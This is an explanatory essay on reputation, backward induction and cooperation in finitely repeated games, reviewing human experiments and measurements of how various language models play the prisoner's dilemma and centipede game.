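The first plan is better whenever the chance of meeting the computer is above 4/31, or about 13%. In Computer0, where the chance is 0.1%, cooperation is worthwhile only if human opponents also cooperate, whether sincerely or to build a reputation. Computer0 is therefore the more interesting treatment for the theory, and the possibility of meeting the computer made no significant difference there.

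One explanation is that people already have much larger doubts about one another. *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) describes evidence for this from a repeated investment game studied by Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt in 1988. Camerer and Weigelt gave a small fraction of the second movers payoffs that made them prefer to cooperate. First movers became less trusting as the end approached, and second movers became more likely to defect, as the theory predicts. The exact rates made sense only if first movers believed that a further 17% of second movers would cooperate against their own financial interest. When Camerer and Weigelt removed the special payments, the new results fitted the equilibrium for a 17% prior surprisingly well.

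If people already believe there is around a 17% chance that their opponent is cooperative, telling them about a 0.1% chance of a cooperative computer should hardly affect them. This prior has some basis in fact. In the Strangers treatment, where reputation was useless, Andreoni and Miller found that subjects still cooperated steadily after 200 rounds, and concluded that a significant number really were altruistic.

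Later tests were less favourable to the theory. When John Neral and Jack Ochs changed the payoffs in the investment game, players responded in the opposite direction to the equilibrium prediction. Yun Joo Jung, John Kagel and Dan Levin tested a version of the chain-store game and found departures from equilibrium that no such prior could explain. Russell Cooper and colleagues looked at individuals instead of averages in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that only 25% played consistently with reputation building.

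### What if players can see each other's records?

Cox and colleagues tried to remove doubt about the opponent rather than add it. They recruited 264 students at Ohio State University to play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Andreoni and Miller's, but one player moved first in each round and the other responded.

In the last round of this game, a first mover who cooperates gets 7 if the second mover reciprocates and 0 otherwise, while defecting guarantees 4. Under the reputation theory, the first mover should therefore cooperate only if there is at least a 4/7 chance that the second mover is committed to tit-for-tat. As in the chain-store game, each additional round multiplies this threshold by 4/7, so with ten rounds left it is (4/7)¹⁰, or about 0.4%. But if the second mover's record proves that it isn't committed to tit-for-tat, and both players know this, they should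 defect from the start.

The students played five games against different opponents before learning that they would play five more, against new opponents who might see their records. They therefore had no reason to behave well in the first five games just to improve those records. In one treatment, both players saw each other's records. In the other, only the second mover saw the first mover's record, so second movers could still hide their type.

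| | First five games | Next five games |
|---|---|---|
| First movers' cooperation, second movers' records hidden | 43.2% | 53.4% |
| First movers' cooperation, second movers' records revealed | 42.9% | 60.9% |
| Second movers' cooperation, own records hidden | 56.4% | 67.5% |
| Second movers' cooperation, own records revealed | 57.0% | 73.1% |

The figures for second movers show how often they chose to cooperate if the first mover did. Cooperation rose in both treatments, somewhat more when second movers' records were visible. The difference between the treatments is statistically weak, with one-sided p-values of 0.063 for first movers and 0.071 for second movers. Even so, there was no sign of the drop in cooperation that the theory predicts when selfish records are revealed.

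The records didn't always show whether a second mover was self-interested. Of the 67 second movers in the treatment with visible records, 29 had mostly cooperated in the first five games in a way that didn't reveal them as self-interested. The other 38 had either defected early or cooperated at first and then defected for good, which tit-for-tat would not do against a cooperator. Only 10 of these 38 mainly defected from the start in the next five games, while 21 became cooperators. First movers also became more trusting. Of the 26 who had usually defected in the first round, 19 now usually cooperated in that round, compared with 10 of 31 when second movers' records were hidden.

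Cox and colleagues suggest that players guess how long the opponent will keep playing tit-for-tat, without checking whether the guess fits the opponent's incentives. A player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to start defecting in any round does best to cooperate until the second-to-last round. Seeing a record of the opponent's past play can then increase cooperation even if it proves that the opponent is self-interested, because it may show that the opponent usually cooperates for several rounds before defecting.

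Kagel and Peter McGee found support for this in the recorded chats of two-person teams playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The teams tried to predict when their opponents would defect so they could defect one round earlier, but didn't consider that the opponents might be doing the same. Kagel and McGee found no evidence that teams tried to pass for an irrational type.

People do cooperate strategically, though. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let players choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case the game continued. Between a third and two thirds of the second movers who cooperated did so to build a reputation rather than out of reciprocity. People don't need to work out what the opponent believes about their type to know that cooperation is useful only while the game continues.

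### Cooperation unravels slowly

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people learn to defect sooner. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had subjects play 25 ten-round games and estimated the round in which each subject intended to defect first. The average intended round fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the last. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, subjects began defecting later as they played more games. In a session with 14 subjects, the first defection came on average in round 1.5 of the first game and round 5.5 of the twentieth.

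Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to explain this disagreement. They reanalysed data on 340 subjects from five earlier experiments and ran a new one at New York University, in which subjects played up to 30 games. The new games had four or eight rounds, with either easy or difficult payoffs. On the scale used earlier, where mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, the easy payoffs gave a lone defector 2 and a lone cooperator −1.42, and the difficult payoffs gave them 4 and −2.83.

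For each version, they calculated how confident a player must be in the partner before cooperation is worthwhile. Suppose the partner either always defects or cooperates until somebody defects, and the player is choosing between the same two plans. With N rounds, *a* for a lone defector and *b* for a lone cooperator, the required probability of a cooperative partner is

−*b* / (N − *a* − *b*).

The table compares this threshold with what subjects did in games 16 to 30.

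| Game | Required probability | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in last round | Average round of first defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 19.5% | 3.2% | 1.3 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 57.1% | 4.0% | 3.1 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45.2% | 3.8% | 1.7 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88.2% | 3.0% | 5.3 |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the two middle games would have the same threshold, even though one takes twice as many steps of backward induction to solve. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between these two games. Longer games seem to encourage cooperation because they raise its possible rewards, rather than because people struggle to reason back from a more distant last round. This fits the idea that people respond to the odds that a partner will cooperate, although the experiment didn't measure their beliefs.

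The contradictory results about experience came from two kinds of learning. At first, many subjects switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice, most adopted a simple plan of cooperating up to a certain round, as long as the partner did too, and then defecting for good. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted such a plan rose from 57% to 89%. This reduced early defections, so cooperation appeared to be growing. But among pairs who both cooperated in round 1, the most common round for the first defection came about one round earlier with every ten games.

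At that rate, few people would reach the backward-induction outcome in a laboratory session. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could remain above 80% even after long experience, although by the 1,000th game cooperation had fallen to 20% in round 4 and 9% in round 5. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10%. Removing the most cooperative subjects from the simulations sped up the decline only slightly.

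Cooperation may also stop declining before it disappears. Andrew Mao and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. As Embrey and colleagues report, the first defection came earlier with experience, but partial cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players sustained it by never defecting first, even at significant cost to themselves. These players behaved much like the committed types in the 1982 models and were far more common than those models require.

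### Does it matter how skilled the opponent is?

A player may also pass because the opponent seems unlikely to work out the solution. Chess players should be good at reasoning backward and should expect the same of each other, but two studies of them playing the centipede game found opposite results.

In 2009, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that 69% of chess players took at the first step against another chess player, including all 26 grandmasters who had the chance. Chess players did so less often against students. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that the choice depends on whether players are rational and think the opponent is too, not on whether they are altruistic.

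In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) recruited 206 players at two American chess tournaments. In their six-move game, the first player could take $4 and leave $1 for the other player, or pass, and each pass doubled the amounts. Only 3.9% of first movers took the money on the first move, and none of the 16 grandmasters among them did.

The same players also played race to 100. In one version, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. The winner takes everything and no reply can beat this strategy, so neither generosity nor beliefs about the opponent should affect the choice. Nearly 60% of the chess players found the solution, but none of those who played race to 100 perfectly took the money at the first step of the centipede game.

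The chess players' passes therefore don't show that they couldn't reason backward. With these payoffs, a self-interested player should pass at step 1 if the chance that the opponent will pass next is above one in seven, and a grandmaster could easily think it was. The two studies might disagree because their players expected different things of each other, but neither the choices nor the race game measured those expectations.

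*Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2020) isolated beliefs about skill more clearly. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second mover can guarantee a win by removing four minus the number the opponent just removed on each turn. Before the game, each player says which position they want, and a random draw decides whose choice counts. Winning as second mover pays 200 points, winning as first mover pays 500, and losing pays 50.

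Choosing to move first means giving up a sure win in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake. A player who cares only about expected points should do this if the chance of a mistake is above one third.

Rampal trained 74 subjects in twelve rounds of the game and then mixed them with 80 beginners. Each player knew whether the current opponent had trained. By the end of training, nearly all the trained players had learned the solution and chose to move second against each other. Against beginners, they were significantly more likely to choose the risky first position. In a second experiment, players saw only how the opponent had done in a similar game against a computer, and they took the risk more often against opponents who had lost.

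Generosity can't explain this, because only one player can win and the trained players exploited every mistake. They were responding to doubt about the opponent's ability, not its goals. People could have the same doubt about an AI system, but they may instead think that software never makes mistakes in such games. In that case they should take the sure win, even against a program that plays badly.

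### What players want and what they expect

Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, asked players directly about their preferences and beliefs, with payments that rewarded truthful answers. Each subject played one of three six-move centipede games four times. The last two times, they also rated every possible outcome for both players and estimated what the opponent would do.

The versions differed in how risky passing was and in how much a player gave up by being generous. The table's fourth column gives the weight δ at which the first player would rather let the opponent take at step 2 than take at step 1. The fifth shows how often players' own ratings favoured passing even if the opponent took next.

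| Version | Subjects | Chance of a pass that a self-interested first player needs | δ needed to prefer passing at step 1 | Ratings that favour passing regardless | Results in the final game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 54 | 17% | 1/6 | 43.7% | Nobody took in the first three steps |
| High risk | 36 | 67% | 2/3 | 8.9% | More than two thirds ended at step 1 or 2 |
| Winner takes nearly everything | 62 | 78% | 1 | 8.7% | 68% ended at step 1 |

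In the low-risk version, players whose ratings favoured passing passed 90% of the time. A self-interested player therefore had at least a 39% chance of meeting an opponent who would pass out of generosity, well above the 17% needed to make passing worthwhile. More than half of the players without these generous preferences put the chance of a pass above 39%. Healy concludes that self-interested players passed to take advantage of generous opponents, not to trick anyone into thinking they were generous themselves.

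This is the most direct evidence that doubt about an opponent's objectives can lead self-interested people to pass, but it has gaps. If players who expected a pass were counting on generosity rather than mistakes, they should have been more likely to think that the opponent was rational, but the difference was not significant. Errors were also common. Even in the low-risk version, only 58% of players' complete plans were best replies to their stated beliefs and preferences.

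Healy also looked at how a surprising pass changes a player's belief that the opponent is rational. In the low-risk version, nobody was confident both that the opponent was rational and that the opponent would take, so a pass surprised no one. In the version where the winner took nearly everything, a few players did start out confident of both, and after a pass they became more confident that the opponent was rational. This runs against Binmore's objection, which assumes that a pass would be evidence of irrationality, but there were too few cases to draw a conclusion.

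In a separate one-round prisoner's dilemma experiment, 45 of the 147 subjects with usable answers cooperated. For 24 of them, cooperating was the best choice given their stated preferences and beliefs. But 18 of the other 21 had given ratings under which defecting was better whatever the opponent did. Healy suggests that they valued the act of cooperating itself. People with that motive could cooperate even if they knew exactly how the other player would behave, so cooperation alone is weak evidence of what people believe about an AI.

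### Playing against a known machine

People who know they are playing a computer, and know its rule, have no doubt about the opponent's type and no other person to be generous to. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) created this situation with robots that cooperated until the subject defected and then defected forever. The game had no known last round, so the results don't test backward induction, but subjects still played in ways that neither doubt nor generosity explains. First-round cooperation was higher than the theory predicted. Some subjects defected after cooperating, perhaps because they expected the game to end soon. Others cooperated after they had defected, which could no longer help them. Subjects who did better on a measure of cognition made this second error less often.

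Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2016 by comparing how people played a game with other people and with computers, in which players contribute to a shared fund. As Embrey and colleagues describe it, much of the cooperation that researchers had attributed to concern for others was better explained by players misunderstanding how to earn the most money. So when a person cooperates with an AI system in a laboratory game, confusion about the game is one of the first explanations to rule out.

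In Groningen, Sujata Ghosh, Aviad Heifetz and Rineke Verbrugge tested people who knew that their opponent was a computer but not what it was trying to do. The computer often left the backward-induction path at its first move. The researchers told participants that it was still choosing its best plan, given some belief about how they would play. Participants could therefore infer that the computer was aiming for a larger prize than the one it had just given up. On average, they tended to respond as if they had made this inference. Strong belief in rationality supports this forward-looking interpretation, whereas a player reasoning from belief in future rationality would ignore the prize already given up.

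But participants may have been judging how much risk the computer would accept from then on, without considering the prize. The researchers and Harmen de Weerd changed the payoffs to make this less likely and had 50 new participants play 48 games each. The choices still slightly favoured the forward-looking interpretation. When participants explained their strategies, however, they mostly talked about their own attitude to risk and the attitude they thought the computer had, and some also mentioned cooperation or competition. Participants had little reason to be kind to the computer, but the design could not fully separate their beliefs about its goals from their beliefs about its caution.

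People may have stronger expectations of language models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes compared how the same people played against humans and against language models. In the game, each player picks a number, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If everyone reasons this through and expects the others to do the same, they all choose zero.

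People chose lower numbers against language models than against humans, mainly because more of them chose zero. The change came mostly from people who were good at strategic reasoning. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well, but some also expected them to be cooperative. Because each person faced both kinds of opponent, fixed differences in generosity or ability between people can't explain the change.

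Both expectations were reasons to choose zero in this game, but they lead to opposite choices in the centipede game. If A expects an AI in B's position to reason well about its own payoff, A should take at step 1. If A expects the AI to be cooperative enough to pass at steps 2 and 4, A should wait until step 5.

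## How do current AI models play when the last round is known?

In Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, people expected language models to reason well, and some also expected them to cooperate. Researchers have since measured how models play when the last round is known. The results vary so much between models, and sometimes between versions of the same model, that neither expectation is reliable.

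### Ten rounds with a stated end

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by Felipe Affonso, has the largest set of measurements, with 826,990 decisions by 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. Ten of the games test cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gives the payoffs, the total number of rounds, the current round and the full history, and labels the options with neutral letters.

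Across the cooperation games, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated least, in 1.5% of rounds, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most, in 71.5%. The models differed much less in games of coordination and competition. The table shows how often some of them cooperated at the start and end of ten-round games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
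| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Only GPT-5 Nano comes close to the backward-induction prediction of constant defection, and this strategy can score poorly. In the standard version of the game, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, constant defection scores 14, constant cooperation scores 30, and cooperating for nine rounds before defecting in the last scores 32.

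That last plan resembles the play of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1. Affonso compares the Gemini pattern to reputation building in the model of Kreps and colleagues. More simply, these models play as if they had taken only the first step of backward induction, which is enough to find the best plan against tit-for-tat.

Claude Opus 4.6's 57% cooperation rate in the last round combines games against opponents that had been cooperating with games against opponents that hadn't. The most advanced models played only against scripts, such as tit-for-tat, constant defection and random choice. Over the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after it had defected. If Opus 4.6 kept to those rates in round 10, and about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9, it would have cooperated 57% of the time. So the model may have kept reciprocating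 in the last round as it had in earlier ones.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), which reports the last round separately for different partners, supports this reading. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% of the time with extortionist ones, whose strategy is designed to keep them ahead. In the last round, the models generally defected against extortionist partners, but with generous partners Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Claude therefore resembles the committed tit-for-tat player of the 1982 models, while GPT-5.2 resembles the self-interested player who imitates tit-for-tat until it no longer benefits them.

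### Changes from one version to the next

Affonso found that cooperation fell across OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3.

Neither trend is reliable enough to predict how much the next release will cooperate. Among OpenAI's larger models, cooperation was 53.7% for GPT-4.1, 23.0% for GPT-5.3 and 48.4% for GPT-5.4. At Google, it fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

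Two models can also have similar average cooperation rates but play differently in the last round, which matters most for backward induction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated at almost the same rate overall, 69.0% and 70.9%, but in the last round Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32.2% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 58.9% of the time.

These figures are rough for the most advanced models, which met each script only once in each game. Comparisons with the smaller models are unreliable because those models played each opponent five times and also played one another. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time, and Affonso suggests that cooperation may grow with a model's capability. But Haiku's opponents had cooperated in only 50% of the preceding rounds, compared with 72% for Opus 4.6's opponents. If Haiku had faced the same moves as Opus and responded as it usually did, it would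 have cooperated in about 51% of the rounds after the first, instead of 37%. That would close nearly half of its gap with Opus, although the scripts' moves also depended partly on how each model played.

### Not every late defection is an endgame effect

A model may stop cooperating in the last round for reasons unrelated to the end of the game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested newer models in a game where a group has ten rounds to contribute enough to a shared pool to reach a target. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped contributing in round 10 when the group had already reached the target, so another contribution would have achieved nothing. Qwen3-235B, from Alibaba, seems to have stopped because it was the last round.

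OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a different problem when it played with copies of itself. Groups that were exactly on pace before the last round reached the target in 92% of 99 games, while groups that were ahead of pace reached it in only 27% of 26 games. When a group was ahead, not everyone had to pay, so each copy could leave the payment to the others, and too many did. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose payment would decide the outcome can have a selfish reason to make it.

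Faulty records can also look like an endgame effect. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had first scored their models against a last round that the prompts never mentioned. They found a second error in the same data. Some models used up their word limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of the 1,920 moves recorded for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Cooperation appeared to fall to 76%, but it stayed at about 89% or more when only real answers were counted.

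### Eight models in the six-move centipede

Saponara and colleagues described each of the six positions to eight models and asked for a single letter, X to take or Y to pass. They treated each model's probabilities for the two letters as its chances of taking and passing. This gave them a complete plan for every model, including moves at positions that its earlier choices would probably keep it from reaching. The models could not reason before answering.

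GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma-4-31B were almost certain to take at most steps, as was GPT-5.4 from step 3 on. GPT-5.4 Mini and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B were less likely to take at step 4, where B moves. GPT-5.1 was the least likely to take overall, and its probability of taking rose sharply only in the second half of the game.

The researchers also tested a version with a fair ending, in which a pass at step 6 gives both players 140 instead of nothing. Under backward induction, players should still take at every step, because B gets 180 by taking at step 6. GPT-5.1 passed at every step. Saponara and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 may have lost this generosity because OpenAI was correcting a tendency to please users, but they have no direct evidence.

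Play that matches the equilibrium doesn't show that a model has worked backward. GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen3.5-9B each had less than a 23% chance of answering all the comprehension questions correctly, while most of the other models had over 97%. The two small GPT models almost always failed the question about what B gets if B passes at step 2 and A then takes. The answer is 30, which B must compare with the 60 from taking to see why taking is better. So GPT-5.4 Nano usually made the recommended move without reliably knowing a payoff that the recommendation depends on.

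The models were also much more predictable than people. Across the eight models, the probability of taking at each step differed from the human figure by an average of 0.32 in the ordinary version and 0.46 in the version with the fair ending. People responded to the fair ending, but most models played both versions similarly.

Saponara and colleagues then tried to make the models play more like people by giving them human preferences. In each prompt, they gave the model one participant's answers to six questions about dividing points with another person and told it to act accordingly. Weighting 56 such profiles by how common they were reduced the average gap between the models' play and people's by 25% in the ordinary version and 36% in the other version. Even so, in the ordinary version, a player who tossed a coin at every step would have matched people better than six of the eight models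 did.

The profiles changed play in the expected direction. The study measures prosociality as an angle, where 0° describes someone indifferent to the other person's payoff and 37° is one of the most common human values. The fitted curves, which pool all eight models, give these chances of taking in the ordinary game.

| Step | Mover | Profile at 0° | Profile at 37° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 33% | 14% |
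| 2 | B | 61% | 36% |
| 3 | A | 79% | 50% |
| 4 | B | 66% | 58% |
| 5 | A | 87% | 76% |
| 6 | B | 90% | 93% |

If B played like this, A should pass at step 1 and take at step 3 against either profile. This plan is worth about 48 to A if B has the selfish profile and 65 if B has the prosocial one, compared with 30 for taking at step 1. Even the prosocial B passes at step 4 only 42% of the time, and A would need 45% to justify passing again at step 3. These figures are averages, and a particular model may respond to the same instructions much more strongly or hardly at all.

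### Can the models reason back from the end?

A model might cooperate in the last round because it can't work out the consequences of the game ending, which seems plausible for small, older models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, in a ten-round game for four players. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and every token put into a shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, but the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size.

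The largest model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when each round might be followed by another than when the game had a fixed end. But when the prompt announced the last round, it kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. Teo concludes that these models respond to the general kind of game and do not work back from its end. The sharp drop in round 10 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro shows that this conclusion doesn't extend to larger models.

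The most advanced models can solve some short games. According to *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), they play Nim optimally and tic-tac-toe almost optimally. They do much worse at Connect Four, losing after an average of 10.3 moves, although a perfectly played game lasts at least 20 moves per player. Solving the six-move centipede game takes only six comparisons, so if a frontier model that can reason before answering passes, it's probably not because the calculation is too hard.

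Better calculation doesn't necessarily produce more defection. Affonso compared three pairs of models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised all three pairs' scores on a group of games that includes the centipede, but cooperation hardly changed for Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8% without reasoning and 39.3% with it) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.5% without and 26.5% with). DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated more (36.6%) than its ordinary model, V3 (31.0%).

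Playing well against an unknown opponent also requires drawing inferences about it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models could find a game's equilibrium strategy and could estimate an opponent's strategy from its moves, but they failed when they had to do both and then decide which of two types of opponent they faced. A player in the reputation models has to combine steps in this way, so an AI model that solves the stated game may still draw the wrong conclusion about its opponent from a pass.

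Some models are good at reading opponents, however. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had models play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against 15 kinds of bot with predictable habits, and compared the results with human data from an earlier experiment. The strongest models, including GPT-5.1, won more often than people. GPT-5.1 also passed throughout the centipede with a fair ending. It can evidently exploit an opponent when winning is the only aim, so its generosity in the centipede may be due to disposition. But Saponara and colleagues had turned its reasoning off, which might account for some of the difference.

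### Is it a trained disposition?

Claude models explained their choices in terms of fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Affonso suggests that training may have made cooperation valuable to these models for its own sake, but admits that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation. The comparison across developers can't show which part of training is responsible. Teo provides more direct evidence by comparing the same model before and after it was trained to follow instructions. This training raised first-round contributions, and its effect on them was the largest of any setting tested.

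A player can be disposed to cooperate without caring about the other player unconditionally. Suppose Claude put a fixed weight δ on the other player's payoff. With the standard payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator in the last round lowers Claude's payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 3, which is worthwhile only if δ is above 2/3. Cooperating with a defector lowers Claude's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4, which is worthwhile if δ is above 1/4. Any δ high enough to make Claude cooperate with a cooperator should therefore make it cooperate with a defector too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners in the last round, but the models generally defected against extortionist ones. A rule of reciprocating the other player's past behavior fits these results better than any fixed δ.

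Asking models directly about their preferences is a poor guide to this disposition. When Saponara and colleagues asked the models themselves the six questions about dividing points, the answers changed with the order of the options. GPT-5.4 gave self-interested answers when making its own choice but prosocial ones when asked to predict a participant's choice. The researchers found no relation between the models' answers and how they played the centipede game by default.

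### Recall and wording

The centipede game and the prisoner's dilemma appear in many textbooks, so a model might know the answer without calculating it. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that language models retrieve the standard solutions of familiar games and so don't show people's systematic departures from them. This is hard to reconcile with Claude's cooperation in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, the most familiar game. Claude could be recalling Axelrod's praise of tit-for-tat instead of the proof that rational players defect, but if recall can explain both cooperation and defection, it doesn't predict which one a model will choose.

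Teo proposes a better test, which is to check whether play stays the same when the game is reworded but otherwise unchanged. Saponara and colleagues swapped the player and action labels in the centipede game, and the results held up. This is evidence against a simple preference for one letter, but the game was still easy to recognise.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tried to make recall less useful by having older models play prisoner's dilemmas that could end after any round, against scripts and other language models. Many of the nearly 32,000 explanations the models gave for their moves discussed how likely the game was to continue and what strategy the opponent might be using. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning influenced the choices. But the games had no announced last round, so the results don't show whether the models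 could work backward from one.

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, repeat an earlier experiment on people that compared known and random endings. People had cooperated 21.4% of the time in games of exactly four rounds and 37.6% in games that lasted four rounds on average. The models also cooperated more when there might be another round, but they followed this kind of rule more rigidly than people did.

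Small changes in the prompt can affect play as much as switching to a different model. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), researchers varied how many past rounds they showed to models that answered without reasoning. In one game, Meta's Llama-4-Scout cooperated 0.7% of the time when it saw two past rounds, 99.3% when it saw three, and never when it saw five. Neither a stable preference nor a calculation about the end of the game seems likely to explain that pattern.

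The effect of wording also depends on the model. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described a bluffing game in terms of claims and challenges, then in two drier ways with the same payoffs. GPT-4o Mini bluffed on low values 8% of the time with the original description and about 65% with the drier ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 59%. The new prompts also displayed the permitted moves more prominently, so the new descriptions may not have caused the increase.

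Some frontier models cooperate in a last round where others defect. A difference in trained disposition seems to be the best explanation, since frontier models appear able to reason back a few steps from the end. For small models, and for any model that must answer without reasoning, the evidence doesn't show whether the choice comes from disposition, a failed calculation or the wording of the prompt.

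### Why these results don't give the odds for one AI

In the six-move centipede, A should pass at step 1 if the chance that B always passes is above 5/77, or about 6.5%. One could try to estimate this chance by treating the eight models Saponara and colleagues tested as equally likely opponents. GPT-5.1 alone would then contribute 12.5 percentage points.

Whether 12.5% is enough depends on whether GPT-5.1 passes at step 4. If it does, 12.5% is nearly twice the threshold. If it passes only at step 2, the threshold is 14.3%, and 12.5% falls just short. GPT-5.1's probability of taking starts to rise at about this point in the game, so A's first move could depend on GPT-5.1's choice at step 4, which an average cooperation rate would not show.

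The figure of 12.5% also reflects how the researchers chose their models. They could include only models whose reasoning they could switch off and whose answer probabilities they could see. Four of the eight came from OpenAI, and none were Claude or Gemini models. A needs to know how likely it is to meet each model, which depends on what the other side uses. If most firms in A's industry buy the same product, that product's behaviour matters far more than how models differ across the market.

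Even knowing which AI product is playing may not be enough to predict its moves. An operator can tell the model to maximise profit or to treat partners fairly, give it a longer or shorter record of past play, let it reason before it moves, or replace it with a newer version. An operator that knows what would persuade A to pass may choose these settings with A's reaction in mind.

A's best move depends on whether a few models always pass or every model sometimes does. If one AI in eight passes every time and the rest always take, A should pass at step 1. If every AI passes at random on one move in eight, A should take the 30, because random passes justify passing at step 1 only if they happen on more than one move in seven.

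## What do a good record or a look inside the AI reveal?

Average behaviour across many models doesn't give A the odds for one particular AI. A could instead study that AI's own record or inspect it before playing, but both can be less useful than they seem if the AI gains by looking trustworthy.

### A long record that changes nothing

To see what a record is worth, we can write Bayes' rule in terms of odds. If B is either committed to a rule or self-interested, then after each move

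new odds of commitment = old odds × (chance that a committed B makes this move / chance that a self-interested B makes it).

If both types are certain to make the move, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however many times B repeats the move.

Take the chain store with twenty towns, *b* = 1/2 and a prior of 10% that the monopolist is strong. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a weak monopolist fights any entry while five or more towns remain. Suppose the first sixteen entrants all enter by mistake and the monopolist fights them all. The next entrant should still put the chance that the monopolist is strong at 10%. An entrant who wrongly assumed that a weak monopolist fights only half the time would put that chance at 99.99%.

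The same thing happens in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier and a 10% prior, a self-interested B in a thousand-round game plays exactly like tit-for-tat for the first 928 rounds. Kreps and colleagues write that A "infers nothing" from B's play during those rounds.

A can still rely on B in those rounds because B has a long future to protect. That reason disappears as the end approaches, and B's past good behaviour gives A no other reason to trust it.

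The belief that the monopolist is strong starts to move only in the last few towns, where a weak monopolist no longer imitates a strong one every time. With three towns left and the belief still at 10%, a weak monopolist fights only a third of the time in that town and the next. Each fight there triples the odds that the monopolist is strong, so two fights raise the belief to 50%. Two fights near the end therefore reveal more than sixteen at the start. A fight in the last town would show for certain that the monopolist is strong, but no entrant would be left to use that information.

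### When a record does inform

A single move can rule out one of the types. Tit-for-tat never cooperates right after the opponent defects, so if B does this even once, it can't be committed to tit-for-tat, whatever it did in the previous 928 rounds. Proving that B is committed is harder, because a self-interested player can usually copy the rule. Ability is easier to prove than commitment, since a weak chess program can't imitate a strong one just by choosing to win.

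A weak monopolist may also gain too little from imitating a strong one. If it cares little enough about later towns, it acquiesces at the first entry, so a single fight proves that the monopolist is strong. With *a* = 2, this happens if a weak monopolist values each later town at less than a third of the one before.

Finally, a player may not know which rounds matter. A weak monopolist saves its lapses for the last towns, where they damage its reputation least. A player who can't recognise those rounds has to risk a lapse where others will see it and can still respond.

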